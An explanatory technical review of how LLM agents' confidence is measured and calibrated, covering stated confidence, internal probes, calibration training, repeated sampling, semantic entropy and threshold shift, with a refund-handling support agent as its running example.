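Estimates made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than standard reviews for all three models, despite using less information, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. In one task involving a dark-mode setting in a web browser, the estimate made before the work was 45% and included a warning that the agent would need to know an exact setting name. After seeing a tidy patch, the reviewer gave 82%, but the patch failed.

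The models don't seem to be overconfident because they favour their own work. In a smaller test on 25 tasks, the GPT model and Gemini were each overconfident about both their own patches and the other's. GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. GPT solved more tasks in the main experiment, so its patches may have deserved some of the higher ratings.

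The mid-run estimates fell as the work went on, but by about the same amount in successful and failed runs, and the two groups' averages stayed within 5 points of each other. Claude's average dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and GPT's from 67% to 47%. Claude's dropped slightly more in runs that succeeded (46 points against 38). A trigger with a fixed threshold would have flagged more and more runs as they went on, whether or not they were going wrong. Claude's calibration error was lowest at the halfway point, but only because its falling estimates were then passing close to its real success rate.

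The study tests failure prediction on hard tasks, not OOD detection. Nobody labelled the tasks as familiar or unfamiliar, and the models may have failed mostly on ordinary code that was difficult to change. How overconfident an agent is also depends on how hard the tasks are. An agent that states 75% on everything is overconfident by 40 points if it succeeds 35% of the time, and underconfident by 10 points if it succeeds 85% of the time, as the shop's agent does.

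### Did looking for bugs add information?

The adversarial prompt gave the best calibration for every model. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. In one case, a standard reviewer gave an 85% chance of success to a one-line fix that failed. The fix was supposed to make a library catalogue return an extra identifier. The adversarial reviewer traced the code further, found that a later function would still leave the identifier out, and put the chance of success at 25%.

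A prompt that lowers a reviewer's estimated chance of success for every patch will improve calibration if the reviewer was too optimistic. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared the average fall in the estimate for working and failing patches. A larger fall for failing patches means the prompt has added some information about which patches are bad, while an equal fall means it has only lowered the estimates overall.

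GPT's estimates fell by nearly the same amount on working patches (11 points) as on failing ones (12 points). Platt scaling improved calibration more and takes much less compute. It uses past runs with known outcomes to fit an S-shaped curve that converts each stated number into a success rate. Applied to GPT's standard reviews, it reduced ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the adversarial prompt. But the curve keeps the estimates in the same order, so AUROC stays at 0.58, and with so little separation it probably converts most estimates to something near 35%. That is close to the constant forecast from the first section, which is useless as a trigger.

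For the other two models, confidence did fall further on failing patches than on passing ones, by 18 points against 5 for Gemini and 16 against 8 for Claude. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the added signal is plausible but unproven. An adversarial review also cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for a standard one.

Taking the lower of the "before" and "after" estimates reduced GPT's ECE from 0.42 to 0.32. Taking the higher one gave GPT its best AUROC, 0.68, but made it even more overconfident. Agreement between models was also an unreliable sign of accuracy. With the "before" estimates converted into predictions of success or failure, all three models agreed on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. With the adversarial prompt, they agreed on 44% of tasks, and 38% of the shared predictions were right.

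### Why models overstate their chances

One likely cause is preference training, also called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they will choose, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model scores answers higher for sounding sure, the language model will learn to sound sure.

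Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models favor answers that state high confidence. They took answers that people had compared and attached random confidence scores, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. When two copies of the same answer differed only in this number, the reward models consistently gave the more confident copy a higher score, even if people had rejected the answer. They also found that, on commonsense questions, two language models used a wide range of confidence scores before preference training but mostly used the top of the scale afterward.

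The researchers then retrained a reward model to favour high confidence on preferred answers and low confidence on rejected ones. A small Llama model trained with this reward model had an ECE 6.4 percentage points lower on school maths problems than one trained the usual way, and its accuracy was 2.7 points higher. This is better evidence of a cause than the before-and-after comparison, because the researchers changed only how the reward model treated confidence. The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and answered single questions, so the size of the effect in a large agent is unknown.

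The bias may come more from a dislike of hedging than from a liking for certainty. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones such as "I'm certain" 0.82, and hedged ones −1.86. Human raters showed a similar pattern. They marked down expressions of doubt but did not reward emphatic wording, which was slightly more common in the answers they rejected than in those they chose.

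Preference training can't be the only cause, because Miao and Ungar found that base models, which have had no such training, also state poorly calibrated confidence. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler reason, that developers do not explicitly train language models to state accurate confidence. A model learns to write "90% sure" from text written by people, and that text mostly doesn't show how often those people were right.

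### How tools change the numbers

Different tools also seem to push an agent's confidence in different directions. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, a paper at the ACL computational-linguistics conference, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model either a search tool for factual questions or a code interpreter for maths problems. They tested it without the tool, with a prompt that explained the tool, and after reinforcement learning on using it. To make the comparison fair, they looked only at questions the model got wrong in all three settings. The table shows its average stated confidence on these questions, where lower is better.

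| Questions and tool | No tool | Tool, prompt only | Tool, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, search | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| HotpotQA, search | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| AIME 2024, code | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| AIME 2025, code | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| MATH-500, code | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while the code interpreter made it less confident in them. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the feedback each tool gives. A faulty program often crashes or returns an error message. A search engine nearly always returns something, and the model seems to treat the search itself as evidence that its answer is right.

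Most of the shop's tools are like the search engine. In the headphone case, the policy page loads normally and shows a 30-day limit, and nothing on it suggests that a new law overrides that limit. If Xuan and colleagues are right, fetching the page would make the agent more confident in the refusal.

The model used search only for factual questions and code only for maths, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of the tool from that of the subject. Even with the interpreter, the model stated confidence of 87% or more in maths answers that were wrong, so it was "less overconfident" only in relative terms. The model was also very small, and Xuan and colleagues leave open how the pattern changes with size.

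### Better results on research tasks

A model can be overconfident on every task and still report higher confidence on its better runs. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, found much better separation between successful and failed runs than Kaddour and colleagues did. They tested five open models, from Qwen3.5-27B to the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6, on two sets of questions that require persistent web browsing and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The agent wrote a confidence score at every step, and the score at the last step predicted whether the answer was right with a mean AUROC of 0.85 (range 0.74 to 0.92) across the 15 combinations of model and question set. That last score beat every token-probability measure in all 15.

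The tasks may explain much of the difference. A browsing question typically lists several obscure facts about a person, and an agent that finds someone who fits them all has good reason to be confident. A patch can look right and still break something in a file that the reviewer never opened. The study's own results fit this explanation. Averaged over the five models, AUROC was 0.89 on BrowseComp, where an answer is hard to find but fairly easy to confirm, and 0.79 on Humanity's Last Exam, where confirming an answer can be as hard as working it out. Model size doesn't seem to explain the difference, since Kimi K2.6, the largest model, scored only 0.79 to 0.82.

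Another difference is that the agent in Li, Yu and colleagues' study rated its own work with access to the whole run, while Kaddour and colleagues showed a second instance only the finished patch. The results suggest that deployers should test stated confidence on their actual workload before relying on it. An AUROC of 0.85 on web research is little evidence that stated confidence will work for refunds, and the signals that Oh and colleagues tested on customer-service tasks did much worse.

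### A better estimate inside the model

A model may state an inaccurate confidence because it contains no better information about its chances of being correct, or because it contains that information but doesn't use it when stating its confidence. Miao and Ungar argue for the second explanation. They asked three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters each question 50 times and recorded the share of correct answers. They then trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's internal state, to predict that share before the model began to answer. A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state when asked.

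Both probes worked. For the Qwen model, the first explained about 55% of the variation in accuracy on new questions, and the second about 85% of the variation in stated confidence. But the two sets of weights pointed in nearly perpendicular directions, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer (0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical). In a simplified internal state with only two numbers, one could follow the chance of being right and the other could determine the stated confidence. A harder question could then lower the first number while the stated confidence stayed at 90%.

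Near-perpendicular directions are weaker evidence than they seem, because an internal state contains thousands of numbers, and two random directions in such a large space are almost always close to perpendicular. Miao and Ungar therefore also compared groups of ten directions for each quantity and found them about as far apart as random groups. This rules out a strong hidden overlap, at least of the kind a linear probe can find.

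Miao and Ungar also found that the relationship between confidence and accuracy depends on what the prompt asks for. When it asked only for a confidence rating, the directions for confidence and accuracy were weakly aligned, with a similarity of up to +0.26. When it asked for a rating and a solution together, the similarity fell as low as −0.63, so internal states associated with high confidence tended to be associated with low accuracy. They call this "reasoning contamination", which is a little misleading because their prompt asked for the rating first, and they measured the internal state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. Whatever the cause, asking for the rating in a separate call is an easy precaution.

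To show that the confidence direction controls the stated confidence, the researchers added multiples of it to the model's internal state while the model was writing its rating. Llama's average stated confidence on maths questions ranged from 18% to 86%, depending on the multiple. They then used the accuracy probe to choose a multiple for each question, and ECE fell from 0.15 to 0.04 for Llama, from 0.35 to 0.03 for Mistral and from 0.36 to 0.11 for Qwen.

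A deployer who only wants a trigger can use the probe's prediction as the score and skip the last step, since correcting the text helps only if a person will read the number. The method also needs access to internal states, so it loses the main advantage of stated confidence, and Miao and Ungar tested it only on questions with checkable answers. Still, their findings are consistent with the probe results from coding agents in the previous section.

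### Training a model to state better numbers

Fine-tuning can improve the number without any access to internal states afterwards. ConfTuner, the method from Li, Wu and colleagues, looks at the probability q that the model gives to each possible confidence token, and compares each token's value with the outcome y, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

loss = Σ q(c) × (y − c)², summed over all confidence values c from 0 to 1

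Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.7 to "90%" and 0.3 to "50%". If the answer is wrong, the loss is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.64. If it is right, the loss is 0.08. Over many similar questions, the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the token closest to its true success rate. Training therefore requires only a record of whether each answer was right, and 2,000 questions were enough.

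Li, Wu and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and tested them on other HotpotQA questions. They measured calibration error (ECE) and how well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC). For Llama, ECE fell from 0.48 to 0.04 and AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.74. For Qwen, ECE fell from 0.63 to 0.42 and AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.72. For Ministral, ECE fell from 0.68 to 0.10 and AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.79. Llama's stated confidence became almost perfectly calibrated, but the separation that a review trigger depends on improved only a little. A trained Llama model also rated the answers of GPT-4o, a closed model, with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.70 for GPT-4o's own ratings.

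Reinforcement learning can train the answer and the confidence together. One common reward for an answer given with confidence p is:

right answer: 1 − (1 − p)²
wrong answer: −p²

If a model states confidence p and its chance of being right is s, its average reward is 2ps − p², which is highest when p equals s. But this reward gives the model little incentive to attempt hard questions. A model with a 20% chance of being right that states 20% confidence gets only 0.04 on average, while one that gives a worthless answer with zero confidence gets 0.

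When Xuan and colleagues trained their small search agent with this reward, its ECE on Natural Questions fell from 0.53 to 0.09 and its AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.94, but its accuracy dropped from 43% to 22%. Part of the rise in AUROC probably came from the extra wrong answers, because a worthless answer with zero confidence is easy to recognise. They then added a fixed bonus for every right answer, so that even the least confident right answer earned more than any wrong one. Accuracy recovered to 46%, but ECE and AUROC improved less, to 0.30 and 0.70.

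Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used the original reward on factual questions and did not see the loss in accuracy, which rose slightly from 34.5% to 35.8%. ECE fell from 0.38 to 0.05, and the Brier score fell from 0.50 to 0.17. A constant forecast of 35.8% would have had a Brier score of 0.23, so the model had learned to tell which questions it was more likely to get right, as well as to lower its confidence overall. Their analysis of the trained model also supports Miao and Ungar's explanation, because training left the model's internal representations almost unchanged and mainly affected how it chose the digits of the confidence score.

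In a second experiment, Guo and colleagues trained a model to write an uncertainty marker during its reasoning whenever a step seemed unreliable. The reward was 5 for a right answer without the marker, 3.5 for a right answer with it, 0 for a wrong answer with it and −2 for a wrong answer without it. If s is the chance of being right and the marker doesn't affect the answer, using the marker gives a higher expected reward when 3.5s > 5s − 2(1 − s), which is when s is below about 57%. The reward therefore builds a threshold into the model. A team that can do only a few reviews could adjust the threshold on a numeric confidence score, but it would have to retrain the model to change when the marker appears.

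On a development set, the system built on this marker flagged 576 of 653 wrong answers (88%), and 83% of the answers it flagged were wrong. An untrained model prompted to use the marker flagged 15% of its wrong answers. Across six sets of factual questions, however, the marker accompanied only 59% of wrong answers, up from 38% before training. Even among familiar kinds of question, the share of wrong answers flagged seems to depend heavily on which questions are tested.

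Guo and colleagues used the marker to trigger a document search, and note that coding and agent tasks may need several markers for different kinds of failure. An agent's run also has many steps but only one final outcome. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) uses that outcome as the training target for the confidence stated at every step.

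## What do repeated samples reveal, and what do they miss?

A deployer can also estimate an agent's confidence by running the same request several times and comparing the results. A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so ten runs of one prompt can produce ten different replies. If nine of the support agent's ten replies refuse a refund, the agent favours refusal much more strongly than if five refuse it and five grant it. This consistency check needs only the text of the replies, so it works with closed models, but each extra sample requires another model call.

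### From a majority vote to an entropy

The simplest way to use repeated samples is to take a majority vote. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 worked solutions to each problem and kept the most common final answer. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. They hypothesised that correct solutions tend to reach the same answer by different routes, while mistakes lead to different answers. The share of samples that agreed with the majority was highly correlated with accuracy, so they suggested treating low agreement as a sign of low confidence. Weighting each vote by the solution's length-normalised probability gave 74.1%, no better than plain counting, because the model assigned similar probabilities to all its solutions.

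Counting votes requires answers that can be matched exactly, such as numbers. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) adapted the idea to longer prose. In its experiments, GPT-3 wrote 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and then 20 more passages from each prompt. In the best version of the method, another model compares each sentence of the original passage with each of the 20 samples and answers whether the sample supports it. The sentence's score is the share of "no" answers.

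Human annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. Averaged over all levels of recall, precision in identifying these sentences was 93% for SelfCheckGPT, 88% for the best token-probability measure and 73% for guessing. Four samples worked almost as well as 20 for ranking whole passages by accuracy.

Semantic entropy, which *Semantic Uncertainty* introduced, groups the sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread over the groups. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. A small model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another checks both directions, and it matched manual labels 93% to 96% of the time on short answers. For the shop, "no refund, but here is a voucher" implies "no refund", but the reverse doesn't hold, so these are two groups. The score is:

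semantic entropy = −Σ p(meaning) × ln p(meaning)

Suppose the agent refuses the refund outright in six of ten samples, refuses it but offers a voucher in three, and grants it in one. These outcomes contribute 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23 to the entropy, which totals 0.90 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The entropy of ten samples ranges from zero, when all have the same meaning, to 2.30 nats, when all have different meanings.

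The original method adds up the sequence probabilities in each group, but counting the samples in each group works when a provider doesn't return probabilities. Grouping answers by meaning can lower the entropy a lot. If a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 nats over wordings but 0.33 over meanings.

### When every sample is wrong in the same way

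In the headphone case, the agent might refuse the refund in all ten samples because it is following the shop's policy page. The entropy would then be zero, as it would be for ten correct answers.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* covers only answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that something irrelevant, such as the random seed, can change them. For example, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes the wrong one. The paper distinguishes these errors from those a model makes consistently because it was trained on false data, and from systematic failures of reasoning or generalisation. An agent's mistake on an unfamiliar task could well be a systematic failure of generalisation.

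The first section's distinction between types of uncertainty helps explain the gap. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) equates semantic entropy with the uncertainty within a single model, which excludes disagreement between equally plausible models. Taking more samples from one model therefore cannot reveal that an equally plausible model would have granted the refund.

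A small sample can also be unanimous by chance. If an agent gives its usual answer 90% of the time, there is about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that ten samples will all contain that answer.

Manakul and colleagues' results suggest that repeated errors matter in practice. When they compared GPT-3's sentences with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article instead of the 20 samples, the correlation between the method's scores and human judgements of whole passages rose from 0.78 to 0.86. Part of the difference probably comes from false statements that appeared in several samples, and part from true ones that appeared in few.

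### Do unfamiliar inputs scatter the answers?

A consistency check can catch failures on unfamiliar inputs only if those inputs produce varied answers. Manakul and colleagues explain why they might. A model trained on a lot of text about Lionel Messi will nearly always continue "Lionel Messi is a" with "footballer". It has no such basis for "John Smith is a", so its probabilities are spread over many professions. Their results on GPT-3's passages fit this explanation, but they drew their subjects from the longest 20% of articles to avoid very obscure people, so the test left out those likely to appear least in GPT-3's training data.

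Wang, Wei and colleagues ran a small test on unfamiliar inputs. The examples in the prompt showed how to join the last letters of two words, and the test problems had four words. Voting across 40 samples raised PaLM's accuracy from 65.8% to 70.8%. A vote can correct an error only if other samples reach a different answer, so at least some of the errors did not appear in every sample. A smaller model, UL2, scored 0% with or without voting. The researchers did not report how often all 40 samples made the same mistake. The problems were also unfamiliar only compared with the examples in the prompt.

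Other evidence suggests that a model can fall back on a default output. Ren and colleagues' summariser wrote a stock sentence about copyright for some CNN articles. This looks like a default, but they did not sample each summary repeatedly to check.

Common misconceptions are another likely source of stable errors. Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi (2026), in *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy*, tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that measures how often models repeat human falsehoods. With Mistral-7B, semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.73 on ordinary trivia, so misconceptions did not make the method much worse. But misconceptions are common in training data, so a model's errors on them may not resemble its errors on something new.

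Wrong answers seem to vary across samples in some cases and repeat in others, probably depending on whether the model has a plausible default answer. The support agent might invent a different delivery time in each sample if it has no information about the courier and nothing to look up. But it will probably refuse the headphone refund every time if it has been given a 30-day policy. Agents usually work from tool results, so they may repeat the same error more often than models answering trivia from memory.

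### Consistency compared with other signals

Repeated sampling takes more compute than reading token probabilities or asking the model to state its confidence as a number, so it needs to provide information that they don't. Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, compared these signals on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model using BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), SQuAD (questions about a given passage), TriviaQA (trivia) and GSM8K. To measure sample consistency, they drew five answers and averaged the similarity of each pair.

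They also tested Confidence-Consistency Aggregation (CoCoA), which combines sequence probability with agreement among ten further samples:

uncertainty = −log(probability of the answer) × average dissimilarity to the other samples

The table gives AUROC for separating right from wrong answers, with ECE in brackets. Hobelsberger and colleagues did not report sample consistency on BoolQ or GSM8K.

| | Stated confidence, asked once | Sequence probability | Sample consistency | CoCoA |
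|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.65 (0.18) | 0.67 (0.20) | – | 0.69 (0.16) |
| SQuAD | 0.57 (0.12) | 0.84 (0.12) | 0.76 (0.15) | 0.84 (0.06) |
| TriviaQA | 0.70 (0.31) | 0.84 (0.15) | 0.79 (0.13) | 0.84 (0.17) |
| GSM8K | 0.55 (0.34) | 0.84 (0.10) | – | 0.79 (0.08) |

The paper concludes that CoCoA is the most reliable method overall, but the case for using it to trigger review is weaker, because a trigger depends on how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. Sequence probability matched CoCoA's AUROC on SQuAD and TriviaQA and beat it on GSM8K, without any extra samples. Consistency alone did better than a single stated confidence but worse than sequence probability. The comparison isn't exact, because the methods did not all score the same answers. On TriviaQA, 51% of answers were right in the consistency test and 61% in the two tests that used probabilities. A deployer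 whose provider returns no token probabilities might still reasonably choose consistency.

Hobelsberger and colleagues also tried accepting only answers with a CoCoA confidence above 0.8. On TriviaQA, this threshold would send 236 of 500 answers to a reviewer, including about 162 of the 196 wrong ones (83% recall, 69% precision). On BoolQ, recall was about 86%, but 336 of 500 answers would need review, and only about 27% of those were wrong.

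Because CoCoA multiplies its two terms, complete agreement between samples makes the uncertainty zero even if the model gave the answer a low probability. For high-risk uses, Hobelsberger and colleagues suggest taking the larger of the two terms, so that either one can flag an answer. That rule would send more answers for review, but it still wouldn't flag the headphone refusal if the agent gives the refusal a high probability and repeats it.

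### Treating near-agreement with more suspicion

Karimi and colleagues designed Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy to catch cases where most samples agree on a wrong answer. The method turns ten sampled answers into vectors with a sentence encoder and groups nearby ones. Each answer belongs partly to every group, to a degree that depends on how close it is to the group's centre. The method then computes the entropy over groups, scaled from 0 to 1, and raises it if the main group looks fragile, for example because it is small or its answers differ a lot.

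In their example, a model asked for the capital of Australia answers Sydney nine times and Canberra once. The partial memberships give Sydney a weight of 0.87 and Canberra 0.13, for a score of 0.55, just below the threshold of 0.58. The adjustment raises the score to 0.62, so the system withholds the answer. If all ten samples had said Sydney, they would have formed a single group with a score of zero. The adjustment would have left that score at zero, because it multiplies the odds, score ÷ (1 − score), by a factor between 1 and 2. The method can therefore raise the score when one sample disagrees, but it cannot detect an error that every sample shares.

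On TriviaQA with Mistral-7B, the adjusted score had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.77 before the adjustment. Its lead over the best of three newer methods was smaller (0.87 against 0.85) on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers marked an answer correct if its embedding was close enough to the reference answer's, and they used the same embeddings to group the samples. If the encoder gives two different answers similar embeddings, both the score and the correctness label may be wrong. On the Llama model, the procedure took 6.4 times as long as generating a single answer, and sampling took up most of that time.

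The word "conformal" refers to how Karimi and colleagues set the threshold. They take the model's correct answers to past prompts and choose a threshold that would have accepted, say, 90% of them. They write in the abstract that this limits the error rate among accepted answers, but their theorem is instead that the system will accept a correct answer with a probability of at least 90%. A system that accepted every answer would also meet that condition.

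When the researchers tested the 90% setting, about 9% of accepted answers were wrong, which is encouraging but not a guarantee. The theorem also assumes that new prompts are statistically similar to past ones, and an unfamiliar task may break that assumption.

### When do two actions count as the same?

All these methods compare answers by their meaning, but an agent's actions also need to be compared by their effects. The support agent could refund an order by calling the refund tool, or by cancelling the order in a system that issues the refund automatically. The two calls look different but leave the customer with the same amount of money. Refunds of $40 and $400 differ by a single character, and a sentence encoder might put them in the same group.

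The way Oh and colleagues model an agent's run suggests a better test. In their model, the database's next state follows from its current state and the agent's action. Two actions could therefore count as equivalent if they lead to the same database state, which a deployer could check by running each on a copy of the database. This isn't enough for lookups, because they all leave the database unchanged. The test would treat fetching the shop's return policy and searching for current consumer law as equivalent, even though only the search could reveal the 60-day rule. For lookups, the check should also compare what the tools return.

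Even a perfect test of equivalence would raise some false alarms. An agent may look up the order first in half its samples and the policy first in the other half. The entropy of that step is 0.69 nats, though either lookup can safely come first. Checking only the consequential actions, such as sending the refusal or paying out money, would avoid many of these alarms.

### Repeating a step or a whole run

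A deployer can sample several proposals for the agent's next action and carry out only one, or repeat the whole run from the start. Oh and colleagues consider consistency methods infeasible for long runs because of the computation required, and they did not test any on their customer-service tasks. The number of model calls depends heavily on what is repeated. Ten repeats of a 20-step run take about 200 calls. If two of the 20 steps can't be undone, a single run that samples five proposals for each of those two and one for every other step takes 28. Asking for several proposals in one call could reduce the number further. When Hobelsberger and colleagues requested five answers in one call instead of five separate calls, AUROC was the same on TriviaQA and only 0.02 lower on SQuAD.

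However, proposals for the next action all share the same history. If the agent misread the order date at its second step, every proposal at the tenth step will rely on the wrong date, and the proposals may agree perfectly. Lin and colleagues note that errors at different steps are correlated for this reason. Repeating the run from the start takes more computation, but it gives the agent another chance to read the date correctly, so disagreement between the final results could expose the mistake.

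Whole runs are also hard to repeat safely. The shop can't refund a customer ten times or ask her to repeat the conversation ten times to see whether the agent is consistent. To repeat a run safely, it would need a copy of its database and a simulated customer. The simulated customer might answer differently each time, so the runs could diverge even if the agent behaved consistently. A simulator built from past tickets might also leave out what is new about the task.

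The experiments by Wang, Wei and colleagues, Manakul and colleagues, Hobelsberger and colleagues, and Karimi and colleagues all used single questions or passages. They support the idea that disagreement can predict a wrong answer, but they don't measure how well disagreement between an agent's actions predicts a failed run. An agent may easily recover from a low-consistency step, and a run can fail even when every step is perfectly consistent.

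### Asking a different model

When a model repeats a mistake across samples, a second model might still answer correctly. *SAC3* (2023) extends the usual check by rewording the question and by asking a second model. In its example, the second model correctly answers that 3691 is prime, contradicting the first. Rewording can expose an answer that depends on the phrasing of the question, but it adds no information about a law the model has never seen.

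How much a second model helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose two agents each decide correctly in 80 of 100 refund requests, where the only options are to grant or refuse. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 4 requests, and they will disagree on about 32. The first agent will be wrong on about 16 of those 32, so sending disagreements to a reviewer would catch about 80% of its errors.

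Now suppose that both agents are wrong on the same 15 requests because they learned from similar text. They disagree on only 10 requests, and the first agent is wrong on 5 of them, so the check catches 25% of its errors. When they agree, they are right 83% of the time, only slightly more often than either agent alone.

Many models are trained on overlapping web text, so several can learn the same false claim if it is common online. Models can also agree on wrong answers in harder judgements. In Kaddour and colleagues' coding tests, three models from different companies agreed on 87% of their forecasts of success, but only 13% of those shared forecasts were right.

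Even two models trained on entirely different data could agree on the headphone refusal, because both would read the same outdated policy page. Giving the second model access to current consumer law would help more than choosing one from a different developer.

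## What happens to confidence scores when the inputs shift?

A confidence score can trigger human review only after somebody picks a threshold, usually from past runs with known outcomes. If the shop expands to another country or starts selling hearing aids, new requests will differ from the ones used to set the threshold, and three things can go wrong. The scores can lose their calibration, so that runs scored 0.9 succeed only 60% of the time. They can stop ranking failures below successes. Or the old threshold can let through a different share of the failures without review.

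Suppose 500 of 1,000 runs score above the threshold and go ahead without review. If 90% of them succeed, 50 failures go undetected. After a shift, 500 runs still pass the threshold, but only 60% of them succeed, so undetected failures rise to 200. The scores are the same and reviewers get as many runs as before, so a dashboard of scores and review counts would look normal. If the 500 runs sent to review contained 200 failures before the shift and 300 after it, recall, the share of all failures sent to review, has fallen from 80% to 60%.

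A threshold can fail even when the scores still rank every successful run above every failing one. Suppose failing runs score between 0.5 and 0.6, successful ones score between 0.8 and 0.9, and the threshold is 0.7. If a shift adds 0.15 to every score, about half of the failures will pass, although the AUROC is still 1. Labelled runs from the new distribution would be enough to correct the threshold or the calibration, but if the scores no longer separate successes from failures, the deployer needs a different signal.

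### Using a threshold on a different dataset

Most studies report AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold and so can't show whether a threshold set on one dataset still works on another. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, set thresholds on one dataset and tested them on another. They compared 19 uncertainty scores on Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, using 500 questions to set each threshold and 1,000 to test it. The questions came from two factual datasets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and a school maths dataset, GSM8K.

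Their measure is average recall error (ARE). For a target recall r*, they find the threshold that catches that share of wrong answers in the calibration set, then record the recall r that it achieves on the test set:

ARE = average of |r* − r| over targets from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.001

If a threshold should catch 80% of wrong answers but catches 68%, the error for that target is 0.12. It would also be 0.12 if the threshold caught 92%, so ARE doesn't show whether the threshold misses too many wrong answers or sends too many answers for review. A low ARE also doesn't mean a score is useful. Random scores would have an ARE near zero, because a threshold that flags 80% of all answers catches about 80% of the wrong ones on any dataset.

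The table shows ARE on TriviaQA for nine of the scores. The column headings give the model and the dataset used to set the threshold.

| Score | Llama, TriviaQA (no shift) | Llama, Natural Questions | Llama, GSM8K | GPT-4o-mini, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised probability | 0.030 | 0.093 | 0.103 | 0.049 |
| MARS | 0.035 | 0.025 | 0.077 | 0.040 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 | 0.045 |
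| Eccentricity | 0.040 | 0.037 | 0.069 | 0.050 |
| Degree matrix | 0.041 | 0.033 | 0.169 | 0.142 |
| P(True) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 | 0.200 |
| Stated confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 | 0.142 |
| LARS | 0.035 | 0.117 | 0.130 | 0.289 |
| SAPLMA | 0.046 | 0.029 | 0.142 | – |

MARS is a token-probability score that gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for answering the question. Eccentricity and Degree matrix measure how similar several sampled answers are. LARS and SAPLMA are small trained models. LARS takes the question, the answer and its token probabilities as input, while SAPLMA uses the language model's internal states.

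Without a shift, most scores had an error below 0.05 on Llama. Stated confidence had a much larger error, probably because the model mostly wrote a few round numbers, which left few places to set a threshold. When thresholds were set on maths questions, P(True) went from one of the best scores to one of the worst, a drop that a deployer would have missed by testing only on familiar questions.

Bakman and colleagues conclude that only MARS, semantic entropy and Eccentricity stayed reliable across datasets, and that every other score had an error above 0.10 in at least one setting. But in their figures, a variant of Eccentricity also stayed below 0.10, and length-normalised probability exceeded it only slightly, at 0.103, so which scores count as reliable depends partly on the cutoff. The three scores they named also did best when the researchers set thresholds on trivia and tested them on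 maths, with errors of 0.05 to 0.09. However, an error of 0.07 is about twice what these scores had on Llama without a shift.

The LARS result is surprising because LARS's training data included questions from all three datasets. Its error on GPT-4o-mini still rose from 0.048 to 0.289 with thresholds set on maths questions, and to 0.395 with the two datasets' roles reversed. So a scorer trained on both kinds of question can still need a different threshold for each.

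### Correcting overconfidence with a temperature

If scores are too high, a deployer can try to rescale them. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw score z for each option by a number τ, the temperature, before converting the scores into probabilities:

probability of option i = exp(zᵢ ÷ τ) ÷ Σ exp(zⱼ ÷ τ), summed over all options j

Suppose the support agent's raw scores are 2 for refusing a refund and 0 for granting it. At τ = 1, the probability of refusing is 88%. At τ = 2 it is 73%, and at τ = 0.5 it is 98%. The deployer picks the τ that gives the correct options in a labelled calibration set the highest average log probability. Changing τ never changes the top option, so accuracy stays the same. With only two options, the order of the confidence scores doesn't change either, so AUROC stays the same.

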